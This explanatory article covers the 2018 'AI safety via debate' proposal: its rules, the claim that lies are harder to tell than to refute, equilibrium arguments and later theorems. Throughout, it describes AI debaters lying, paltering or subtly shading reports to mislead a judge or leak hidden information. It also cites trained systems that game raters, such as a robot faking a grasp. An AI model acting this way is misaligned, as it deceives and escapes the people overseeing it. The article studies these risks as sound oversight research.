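# AI safety via debate: the 2018 proposal and the argument that honesty wins

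## The 2018 proposal and the rules of the debate game

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems. Two systems answer the same question and then argue about it in front of a human judge, who picks one winner. The training rewards only winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, released in May 2018. They wanted to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, in cases where people cannot tell by looking whether a system has done it. The proposal depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to keep up than to expose in such a debate.

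In 2018, Irving and colleagues described debate in ordinary language as "proposal only", and the one experiment they reported had programs arguing over images of handwritten digits. Researchers were still publishing new variants of the game in late 2026, and Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that Irving now leads, lists debate among the areas it hopes to work on.

### Supervising work that one cannot check

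The simplest way to train a machine is to show it what to do. For example, a person repeatedly picks up a block with a robotic gripper, and the machine learns to imitate them. This doesn't work for tasks the person can't do, but often they can still recognise success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from a person's judgments. The person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot needed about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, but the robot trained on the formula flipped less elegantly.

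The weakness of rating is that it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. In the same project, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers drew thick lines into the scene to help raters judge depth. That is fine for a robot hand, but it is much less clear what would help raters judge an answer in advanced physics. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of follow-up work at OpenAI in 2019, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson. The likely result is lazy and incorrect answers.

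Something similar now happens in language models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After the training, more than 80% of its responses earned the evaluator's top mark, a 48% increase. On one of the benchmarks, the model also produced more of every kind of misleading language the study counted, including weasel words and unverified claims.

Irving and colleagues order these cases by how hard they are for a person to supervise. In the easiest case, the person can demonstrate the task. In the next, the person cannot do the task but can judge the result. In a harder case, the answer may contain a flaw that the person could not find but would recognise if someone pointed it out, so one could train a system to point out flaws as well as to give answers. But an alleged flaw can itself be bogus in a way the person does not notice. Something then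 has to point out the flaws in the alleged flaws, and this process has no obvious end.

Irving recalled, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), that for a long time this looked like "ridiculous epicycles", one explanation module stacked on another. AlphaGo changed that view. The program became very strong at the board game Go partly by searching through moves and countermoves. A system that looks for flaws and a second system that looks for flaws in the first one's criticisms are also opponents in a game, and machine learning had just proved very good at games.

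Researchers now call the general problem scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. The problem can arise without superintelligence because, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), debate is attractive because the judge only has to decide between competing solutions rather than solve the problem.

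### The five steps

In its simplest form the game goes as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one side's win is the other's loss.

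The question can be an everyday one. Irving and colleagues give the example "Should we interview Eve?", with Eve's résumé and links to past work attached. They suggest telling the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The statement must be useful as well as true because a debater could otherwise win with a true but irrelevant remark. Step 2 requires each debater to commit to an answer before the arguing starts and keep to it, a rule usually known as precommitment.

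Answers can also be long. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gives the example of a request for a book. Each debater writes one, and they debate which is better. If one book is 300 pages long and has a malicious argument hidden in the middle, the opponent only has to point to that passage, and the judge never reads the rest.

Training would take far more debates than people have time to judge, so the plan is to train another model on human verdicts and have it predict the winner in most games. This helps only if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, which Irving and colleagues assume.

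After training, users can stop the game at step 2 and take the opening answer without running the rest of the debate. This is because training on debates shapes the opening answers. A system that has lost many games by opening with answers it could not defend should have learned to open with better ones. Irving also described more cautious ways of using a trained system. Users could have it play a thousand debates on the same question and see which answer tends to win, or a person who cares a lot about the question could act as judge and hear some of the arguments.

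Under these rules, the judge stays silent until the end. Irving later decided that this was a mistake. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he told Daniel Filan (2022) that people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think in case they have misunderstood something.

### The game theory in plain words

Step 5 makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses, as in chess. This is meant to stop the debaters from colluding. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the two could settle on lies that are consistent with each other.

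Optimal play means that each side makes its best move, assuming the other side will reply as well as possible. Noughts and crosses, for example, ends in a draw when both sides play optimally. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, two players are in a Nash equilibrium when each chooses at random with equal odds. The 2018 paper uses both terms because in some versions of the game the debaters speak at the same time, so neither can choose a best reply to a move it has not seen.

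No real system plays optimally, so the practical substitute is self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies of itself. At first the copies play badly, and a slightly better move is enough to win. As one side improves, the other has to improve as well. Programs had reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way by 2018. Since both debaters can run on the same network, neither should be much cleverer than the other. Irving has also given a more technical reason for wanting exactly two players and a zero-sum payoff, which is that the known algorithms work better for such games than for games with more players or shared gains.

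*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the original paper mentions the zero-sum aspect only briefly and neither formalises nor analyses the game. This seems a little harsh, as the 2018 paper does prove a theorem about debates before an idealised judge who has limited computing power and makes no errors. The objection is right about debates before actual people, where the 2018 paper presents its claims about how the game will go as hopes.

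### Alaska or Bali

The paper's running example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The debaters are Alice and Bob.

Alice opens with Alaska and Bob with Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, Bob can beat any opening short of the best place by naming a better one, so Alice's only safe opening is the best place.

Alice then says that the judge cannot go to Bali because the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that, and Alaska now looks like the better choice. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look better again.

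The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge may be missing a relevant fact. After Bob's opening, the judge might have been quite sure of Bali because they had forgotten about the passport, and one move later quite sure of Alaska because they had never heard of expedited service.

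A helpful friend would also mention that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and what month it is, but the debaters follow a single line of argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, sketches some of the other lines they might have followed. In one, the debater for Alaska complains that Bali is too hot and is told that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The debater then tries "Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer" and gets the reply "It's January." Alaska loses that debate too, arguably by more. The idea is that a skilled debater can foresee which line has the best chance and will choose it, so if Alaska's best line fails, one can infer that the others would have failed too without hearing them. This inference depends on the debater's foresight, and if the debater overlooks a winning line, the result is worthless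 as evidence.

Suppose that Alice, instead of bringing up the passport, had said "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Hawaii is warm and needs no passport, so it may well be the best of the three answers. Alice still loses, because her answer was Alaska and Bob only had to show that something beats it, which he did with Bali. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural, since people in a good discussion learn from each other and change their minds. But they are interested in how the debaters behave at the end of training, when both use the best arguments they have. By then, an Alice who kept losing with Alaska should have learned to open with Hawaii.

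Soon after the paper's release, Wei Dai asked in an online discussion why Alice would bring up the passport at all, knowing that Bob has such a strong answer. A good debater would anticipate Bob's point about expedited service and not mention the passport, and a very good one would not have opened with Alaska. The example illustrates the rules but is a poor guide to how strong players would debate. Irving agreed that it was overly simple and, like Wei Dai, was unsatisfied with the available picture of near-optimal debates.

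### Three differences from a courtroom

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, likens the debaters to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury. The comparison has limits, because both debaters in the game choose what to argue for, whereas a defence lawyer argues for the client whatever the facts are, and somebody in a debating contest has to take the bad side. The rules therefore don't give either debater the job of fooling the judge, but a debater would still have every incentive to learn deception if it won debates.

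Experimenters usually drop this rule because they need a lie to see whether it gets caught. The digit experiment in the original paper fixed one debater as honest and the other as a liar. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one, and required each to stick to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) includes an intermediate setup in which one debater picks a stance and the opponent gets the other. Such tests can show how an honest debater fares against a liar, but not whether debaters who are free to choose would lie.

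The debaters may also give the same answer. If truth is the winning strategy, this should happen often, because contradicting a true statement would lose. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the judge can therefore declare a tie, and ties are expected to be common between strong players. When Wei Dai asked what a debate between two agreeing debaters would consist of, Irving replied that once both have given the same true answer, the rest of the game does not matter. The interesting cases are those where both debaters might settle on an answer that is slightly wrong.

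The third difference is that one exposed flaw is enough to lose. Contest debaters are penalized if they leave any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Here, if Alice offers five arguments, Bob wins by showing that one of them is false or misleading. Short debates depend on this rule, since answering every argument would mean working through the whole tree of arguments and counterarguments. But judges may find the rule hard to apply. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge is tempted to go on believing the convincing one. The researchers think judges may need explicit instructions about this.

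The rule also works poorly for conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence, where no single piece has to hold. The suggested fix is for debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. Wei Dai objected that even an honest and well-calibrated debater will be somewhat overconfident about half the time, and that the opponent can choose which points to study closely and then attack the worst of them. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, but the 2018 rules do not include one.

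## What "harder to lie than to refute a lie" means

The rules of the game allow a debater to lie, and the only check on lying is the opponent. The whole method therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, which is that debaters find it "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting, so people have to run debates to find out. Their other hopes, including the hope that the best play is honest, all rely on this claim.

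"Harder" can refer to the effort a lie takes or to its chance of success. Later in the paper, Irving and colleagues write that lying is harder than arguing against a lie "given a human judge", so success in front of that judge must be at least part of the meaning. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Irving for the Future of Life Institute, paraphrased the claim as it being easier to tell the truth than to lie convincingly, which compares lying with telling the truth instead of with refuting a lie.

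### Effort, existence and winning

Taken literally, the claim is that making up a lie takes more work than exposing it. This looks doubtful as a general rule about human conversation, and the programmer Alberto Brandolini is well known for the opposite claim, that nonsense takes more work to refute than to produce. But training doesn't reward debaters for saving effort. If Alice needs one unit of computing to invent a lie and Bob needs a hundred to find the answer to it, Alice still loses when Bob has a thousand units available.

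Effort matters when debaters have a limited amount of it. Let L be the effort needed to tell some lie, R the effort needed to refute it, and B the most effort each debater can make. If R is never greater than L, then whenever Alice can tell a lie (L ≤ B), Bob can refute it (R ≤ B). This argument depends on both debaters having the same limit. Irving and colleagues accept that if Alice is too strong for Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute.

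The claim can also mean that every lie has a reply that would defeat it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay from December 2020, calls such a reply a "defeater" and assumes that every bad argument has one. The reasoning is that it's hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could explain what was wrong with it. That seems plausible, but a debater may not be able to find the reply. A false proof has a wrong line somewhere, but if the proof has a million lines and Bob has time to read only a thousand, he may miss it. The theorem in the 2018 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

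A stronger version of this reading is that one honest strategy beats every liar. In the weaker version, each way of lying has some strategy that beats it, but Bob would have to know how Alice plays to pick the right one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves the stronger property for its own version of the game, and its authors expect training to be much more stable as a result.

The proposal depends on the claim that a debater who lies wins less often than it would have by being honest, given an equally able opponent and the judge who will actually give the verdict. A lie that takes a lot of work will still spread if it wins. The claim also has to hold for the best lie available, not just a typical one, because even if nine lies in ten fail, a debater that plays enough games will find the one that works.

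*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* states the requirement more strictly. As debaters get better at arguing, their best strategy must converge on valid arguments for true conclusions, or debate adds no guarantee of safety. The word "valid" matters because a debater could defend a true answer with a bogus argument. The rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate should discourage this, but only if the opponent can expose the flaw.

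### True answers have to survive too

Suppose Bob has a good objection to every lie and a bad but convincing objection to every truth. Refuting lies would then be easy, as the central claim requires, but the debates would be worthless because whoever spoke last would win.

So the proposal also needs true answers to survive false attacks. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state both requirements in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), where Alice defends a statement, Bob attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it.

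- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest Alice gets it accepted with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, an honest Bob holds the probability of acceptance down to at most s, whatever Alice does.

The number c has to be larger than s, or the verdict carries no information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for some kinds of problem one can design debates with both properties. If solving the problem directly takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and people have to make only a constant number of judgments. Lying is harder here in a strong sense, because the honest side has the advantage even if the liar has unlimited computing power. But the theorem covers only problems that a known kind of step-by-step procedure can solve, and the researchers list systematic bias in human judges among the issues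 they have yet to address.

In everyday debates, the central claim partly supports the converse. A false attack on a true answer is itself a lie, so if lies are easy to refute, Alice can refute the attack. She needs a turn to do so, though, and in a debate of fixed length nobody can answer the last statement. Irving and colleagues say that by then further argument should no longer be convincing, and that researchers can measure this by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge's opinion is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

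*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers the possibility that every argument, good or bad, has a false reply that convinces the judge at first. It tries to work out how much harder lying would then have to be for honesty to win, using a game scored differently from the 2018 one. A debater earns one point for an apparently decisive reply and loses two if the opponent then defeats that reply. An honest debater who spots a lie should therefore reply only if the chance of convincing the judge is more than twice the chance that the liar will defeat the reply with another falsehood. By this admittedly sketchy calculation, lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth before honesty wins by itself. The factor of two comes from the scoring and doesn't carry over to the 2018 game, but some such threshold applies to any version.

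In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that we must assume convincing false replies cannot always be found. The essay's author prefers to assume only that they are harder to find during training. This weaker assumption is more plausible for human judges, who can probably be persuaded of a great deal. But relying on it is uncomfortable, because training is meant to make the debaters better at finding convincing replies.

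### Lies, mistakes, misleading truths and bullshit

In ordinary speech, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to get someone else to believe it. The debate literature uses the word more loosely. Alice's remark that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob's reply that expedited service takes only two weeks, illustrate the difference.

Alice lied if she knew about the expedited service, but made an honest mistake if she had never heard of it. She might also have said that an ordinary application takes two months, which could be true, and left the judge to conclude that a trip to Bali was impossible. Psychologists call this paltering. Or she might have checked nothing and said whatever seemed likely to win. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* uses "bullshit" to mean talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Frankfurt's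 liar does care about the truth, in order to lead others away from it. A trained debater could easily be a bullshitter in this sense and hardly ever a liar.

Bob can make the same reply to all four Alices, and the judge will see nearly the same debate each time. Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading behaviour only when the other debater has revealed it. An Alice who sincerely believes something false loses if Bob exposes it, and an Alice who lies without getting caught gets the same reward as if she had told the truth. This would be a harsh way to treat people, but it is mostly an advantage for getting correct answers, since a user who misses a flight because of an honest mistake has still missed the flight. However, the training selects for statements that survive attack, and these are the true ones only if false ones tend to be refuted.

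It also means that knowing about a lie is different from refuting it. The 2018 paper suggests letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which should make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Suppose Bob can tell from Alice's network that she knows about expedited passports. He now knows that she is lying, but the judge has only his word for it, and Alice can accuse him of the same thing. To refute her, he still has to point out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined going beyond the original rules and giving Bob tools to show Alice's thoughts to the judge, who could then punish bad motives as well as bad statements.

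Misleading truths fit the central claim worst, because there is nothing false in them to refute. Bob has to supply what Alice left out, and sometimes doing so won't help him win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies debates in which the verdict is correct but one debater still uses its choice of words to pass on something else. In the paper's model, the debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the opponent can challenge any of them. The judge rules against a report only if it is off by more than a set margin, so the debater can shade every report slightly in one direction and still win. The information these shifts carry on a matter nobody asked about can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

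This is a mathematical proof of concept. Holland and colleagues calculate how much information the debate contains, not how far it would sway a real judge. They also describe a partial remedy, in which the opponent checks for persistent leanings across several rounds. Still, a debater could steer a judge this way without saying anything most people would call a lie.

### Why lying might be hard

A liar has to invent details, and each one has to be consistent with all the others and with anything the opponent can bring up. Ten invented details make 45 pairs, any of which may conflict. An honest debater doesn't have this problem because the facts are already consistent with each other.

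Irving gave Perry an example from a practice debate between people who knew computer science. They debated whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A crude liar might give a false definition of NP, but the opponent would point to Wikipedia, the judge would look it up, and the debate would be over. A better liar tells the truth most of the time and departs from it only slightly. The honest debater then asks for a specific algorithm. If the liar answers that there might be one somewhere, the liar sounds weak and probably loses. If the liar makes one up, the liar has many details to defend, and the opponent can work through them until the disagreement is about simple algebra.

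The same thing happens with pictures. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, a debater who has to argue that a cat is a dog claims that the cat's green eye is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green above or below it, and the picture has none there.

Some of this difficulty may be specific to people. When OpenAI staff played the picture game informally, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. Irving and colleagues explained that this was to be fair to the liar, because "it's cognitively difficult to construct a detailed lie". A person improvising a lie will get flustered and forget what they said earlier, but there is no obvious reason why a machine would.

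*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some support to this worry. In one of its experiments, human persuaders had a significant advantage when they argued for the truth, and language models did not. The researchers suggest that the models may be persuasive enough for the truth to matter less, or that people may find deliberate deception difficult. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* gives evidence against the worry, but only for what a model believes, which may not be true. In the persuasion experiment, though, there was no rival to press the persuader for details. The pressure in a debate is supposed to come from that rival, so the proposal can still work if models lie fluently, provided the rival has enough facts to use.

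### A hidden coin and a secret factory

Suppose both debaters have seen how a coin landed, but the judge never will. Alice truthfully says heads and Bob says tails. Bob needs no skill to maintain his lie, because it is consistent with everything Alice can bring up, so the judge can only guess. Irving and colleagues use this example to argue that debaters must be able to reveal evidence that cannot itself be a lie, such as the pixels in their image games.

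If the debaters haven't seen the coin either, Alice can say that nobody knows and challenge Bob to explain how he knows. The 2018 paper proposes that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In this case, Alice can refute Bob's claim to know, even though she can't refute his claim about the coin.

In the online discussion that followed the paper, Wei Dai asked whether a company could get two potential suppliers to debate each other and then buy from the winner. Another participant saw an obvious problem, which is that suppliers have private information. If one of them says that it makes its product out of baby unicorns, the other can't refute this, because it doesn't know the first supplier's production process. Both then have an incentive to give the most dishonest account of themselves that they can. (Unicorns are perhaps a poor choice, since the judge may have views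 about them already, but a false claim about the purity of some chemical would do.)

Unlike the coin, the factory contains a refutation that anyone who walked in could see. The company could give the rival, or an inspector, the right to look inside. That would make some of the suppliers' lies much riskier to tell, though it wouldn't make either supplier more honest by nature.

The participant who raised this problem pointed out that AI debaters can face it even when they work from the same public information, because computing can create private information. Before the debate, Alice could run a long calculation that Bob hasn't run and has no time to repeat, and then lie about the result. Christiano's answer to such worries was that the same model plays both sides and that the debaters might be able to share their internal computations. This should help Bob find out what Alice got, but he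 would still have to convince the judge of it.

### Four conditions

The central claim can hold in a given debate if four things are true of the lie the debater would most like to tell.

1. **A refutation exists.** The hidden coin fails here, and better debaters wouldn't help.

2. **The opponent can find it.** This depends a lot on how the liar has built the argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* imagines a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it support it. Say there are 99 papers and Alice falsely claims that 66 of them are on her side. At least 17 of the 66 must then be wrong, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking a single paper at random. If she claims only 50, there may be just one bad paper among them, and he may have to check them all. The protocol in that paper therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's case hangs on too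 few papers. *Debate update* describes a nastier situation, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and the argument for it is too large for them to locate the flawed step.

3. **The refutation fits into the debate.** Wei Dai gave the example of AI systems that write software. If the debaters can't explain a good design within the limits on length, they will write programs that are small or fast, because size and speed are easier to argue about. Irving agreed that short debates favour answers that one can defend briefly, but said one could also call this a bias towards answers that people can be confident of. It was unclear to Irving which description was more accurate.

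4. **The judge recognises it.** In a made-up example by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater claims to be able to reverse the one-way function that Bitcoin relies on, using a technique called "centriphylation". The opponent makes some technical objections, which a layperson has no means of assessing, and then supplies a file of test inputs on which the method should fail. The liar has to produce the code, and it doesn't work. The judge can get this right without ever learning what centriphylation is supposed to be. Most questions don't come with a program that one can run, and then the judge has to decide whether the last objection was a good one.

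## The argument that optimal play is honest

Irving and colleagues don't claim to have proved that debate makes AI systems honest. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, they write, "we can hope for a few other claims". The first of these is that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The reasoning behind this hope runs through several parts of their paper. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

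1. Every false answer has a winning reply, meaning that the opponent can play on in a way that wins whatever the first debater says next.
2. Some true answer has no winning reply. (Where nobody can know the answer, "I don't know" has to count as true.)
3. A debater who plays optimally never opens with an answer that loses if it could open with one that doesn't.
4. So optimal play never opens with a false answer.
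5. Training by self-play brings debaters close to optimal play.
6. Debaters who are close to optimal play rarely open with false answers.
7. So trained debaters almost always answer truthfully.

The conclusion about optimal play follows if the premises about replies are true. Whether they are true depends on the judge and the question. The part of the argument about training is much weaker.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers only the opening answers. A truthful debater can still choose which correct points to raise, how to frame them and in what order. Holland and colleagues point out that it could use this freedom for its own purposes.

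### Why the best opening is a true one

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a mathematical game in which the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue. If both argue as well as possible, each pair of answers has a definite value, much as a chess position is won, lost or drawn with best play. The debaters can therefore treat the choice of answer as the whole game.

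Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a coin flip decides who speaks first. The game is then the same for both sides, so an optimal strategy never loses on average against any opponent. Suppose also that there is one true answer, and that it beats every false answer by at least m on average, where m is above zero. A debater whose opening answer is false with probability p will then lose by at least p × m on average to an opponent who always opens with the truth. For an optimal strategy, p must therefore be zero.

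This version relies on a weaker assumption than the numbered argument. Even if a lie beats the truth four times in ten, optimal play will avoid it.

If m is zero, the argument fails. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to the true answer, because training might end up in any of them. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah worked out when honesty is the only equilibrium. If convincing false replies always run out before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word and always wins. If they run out on most topics but not all, honesty is usually the best strategy, though a dishonest one sometimes does equally well. If every statement has a convincing reply, honesty is still an equilibrium, but so is lying. Shah argued that no scoring rule could fix this last case, because nothing in the game would let the players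 tell honesty from dishonesty.

### One path through the tree

All the debates that could follow a question form a tree. The question is the root, and each possible opening answer is a branch. Each branch splits into the possible replies, and so on until the statements run out and the judge gives a verdict. If the debaters had ten options for each statement, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways.

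An opening is safe if the debater can win whatever the opponent does. To check this, one works backwards from the verdicts, assuming that each player takes the best branch for them on their turn. A full explanation of why an answer is right therefore includes the whole tree, which nobody has time to read.

The judge sees one path of six statements. Players trying to win chose each statement over nine alternatives, so the judge can learn from this path, whereas a random path would be almost useless. If a strong player's chosen reply fails, the other nine would probably have failed too, as in the vacation debate.

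Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. Two strong players who disagree about whether a position is a win for Black can settle it by playing the position out. An amateur who can't tell whether any single move was good can still check that both players followed the rules and count the score at the end. An amateur can also learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game, although one game is weak evidence when they are close in strength. The researchers describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, as an instance of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

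The comparison with Go makes debate look better than it is in one respect, because a Go game ends with a factual score and a debate ends with someone's opinion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, outlines a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It describes a hypothetical process that writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about every path. That process would involve far too many steps to run in practice. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, and that the process would mostly produce true answers. The comparison with Go supports only the first claim.

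### Counting the primes below 16

The 2018 paper's clearest example is a debate about how many primes are below a very large number. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range. Bob then names the half that he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left. The debate might go like this:

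| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge only has to check that Alice's halves add up and test one number.

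Alice could instead have claimed five primes in the lower half and two in the upper half. Bob would then have named the lower half, and she would have ended up claiming that a number like 4 or 6 is prime. She could also have overcounted one half by three and undercounted the other by two, but then both halves would have been wrong and Bob could have named either. Her two counts must add up to her total, and the correct counts add up to six, so if her total is anything else, at least one count is wrong and Bob can name that half.

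The same goes for every opening except six. If Alice says five, she eventually has to deny that some prime is prime. If she says six, she can split it into four and two and keep telling the truth, and her final claim will be true whichever halves Bob picks. Six is therefore her only safe opening, but she also has to split it correctly, since she would lose with five and one.

For the roughly one trillion numbers below 2⁴⁰, the same debate takes forty halvings, and the judge still tests only one number. But Bob has to know which half is wrong at each step. If he knew only that the total was wrong and had to guess, his chance of catching a careful Alice could be as low as one in sixteen in the small game and one in a trillion in the large one. Debaters of limited power are therefore a serious difficulty.

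Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. On its own, such a judge could settle only the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. With a single debater who supplies a proof to check, the judge could settle those in NP. The theorem's proof is short, because one can write any PSPACE problem as the question of whether Alice, taking turns with Bob, can get the judge to accept whatever Bob says. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no errors and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues warn that these arguments are "analogies only" and don't expect machine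 learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem as a reason to hope that weak supervision need not limit what an AI system can learn to do.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that computing power is the right advantage to model. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of such problems, and is more likely to have learned facts about the world that people haven't. They also object that most theory about debate assumes the debaters know the judge and ignores the fact that debate is a training method, which may never find a winning strategy even if one exists.

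### Debaters who are nearly optimal

Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal play won't mislead the judge on purpose, even if they sometimes miss an argument. They admit that this hope "is far from a solid argument".

Suppose a debater is within δ of optimal, meaning that no opponent can beat it by more than δ on average. If it opens with a falsehood with probability p, and the truth beats any lie by an average margin of at least m (the share of debates won minus the share lost), then an honest opponent beats it by at least p × m, so p can be at most δ/m. If the truth wins 90 debates in 100 against any lie, m is 0.8, and a debater within 0.04 of optimal opens with a falsehood at most 5% of the time. But if the truth wins only 51 in 100, m is 0.02, and the same debater could lie every time. Near-optimal play therefore does little to guarantee honesty unless the truth has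 a clear advantage.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove a result of this kind for a different version of the game. A prover breaks its answer down into smaller claims, an estimator gives each claim a probability, and the prover chooses which one to pursue. The theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other makes the best reply to it. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. This requires that the prover can almost always answer the smaller questions, and that small errors in the answers seldom upset the conclusion. (The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed. The revision dates from July 2026.)

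The theorem also specifies how close to optimal the players must be. Each must be unable to gain ε/ρ^(d+1) or more by playing differently, where d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. In an example the researchers give, where two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, ρ is 4. If d is 5 and ε is 0.01, the theorem guarantees correct answers more than 95% of the time, but only if the players are within about 0.0000024 of optimal, with payoffs that run from −1 to 1. No training run is likely to demonstrate that its players are that close.

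The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a prover could satisfy it while lying about every question of some rare kind. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes honesty the best policy on each single question, under a similar condition on sensitivity. But it has a similar drawback. With the same numbers, the proof guarantees Bob only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in one run of the debate, so he may need thousands of runs to be confident of catching it.

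Counting only wins and losses creates a further problem. In Go, a player who is behind may start a big fight because it raises the chance of winning. It also lowers the expected score, but a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to behave the same way. Suppose Bob is behind and has a one in ten chance of winning if he argues straightforwardly. If only winning counts, he should make a bold misleading claim that raises his chance to two in ten, even though he would lose badly if it failed.

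A losing debater may also gamble by searching for a subtle point that turns out to matter, which would be useful. Users normally take only the opening answer, so a desperate lie late in a debate does not reach them. Such lies do harm indirectly, because if they let false openings win two debates in ten instead of one, m falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and training pushes less strongly towards the truth.

The suggested remedy is for the judge to give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the opposite score. Suppose Bob averages −0.3 by arguing straightforwardly, while the gamble gets him 0.2 the 20% of the time it works and −0.9 otherwise. The gamble then averages −0.68, so he does better to argue straightforwardly. But scoring how well each side did is harder for judges than only picking a winner.

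### When both debaters give the same answer

If both debaters open with the truth, they tie, and neither could have done better by opening with a different answer. This is why Irving told Wei Dai that the rest of the game doesn't matter. The case where both debaters open with the same slightly wrong answer is harder.

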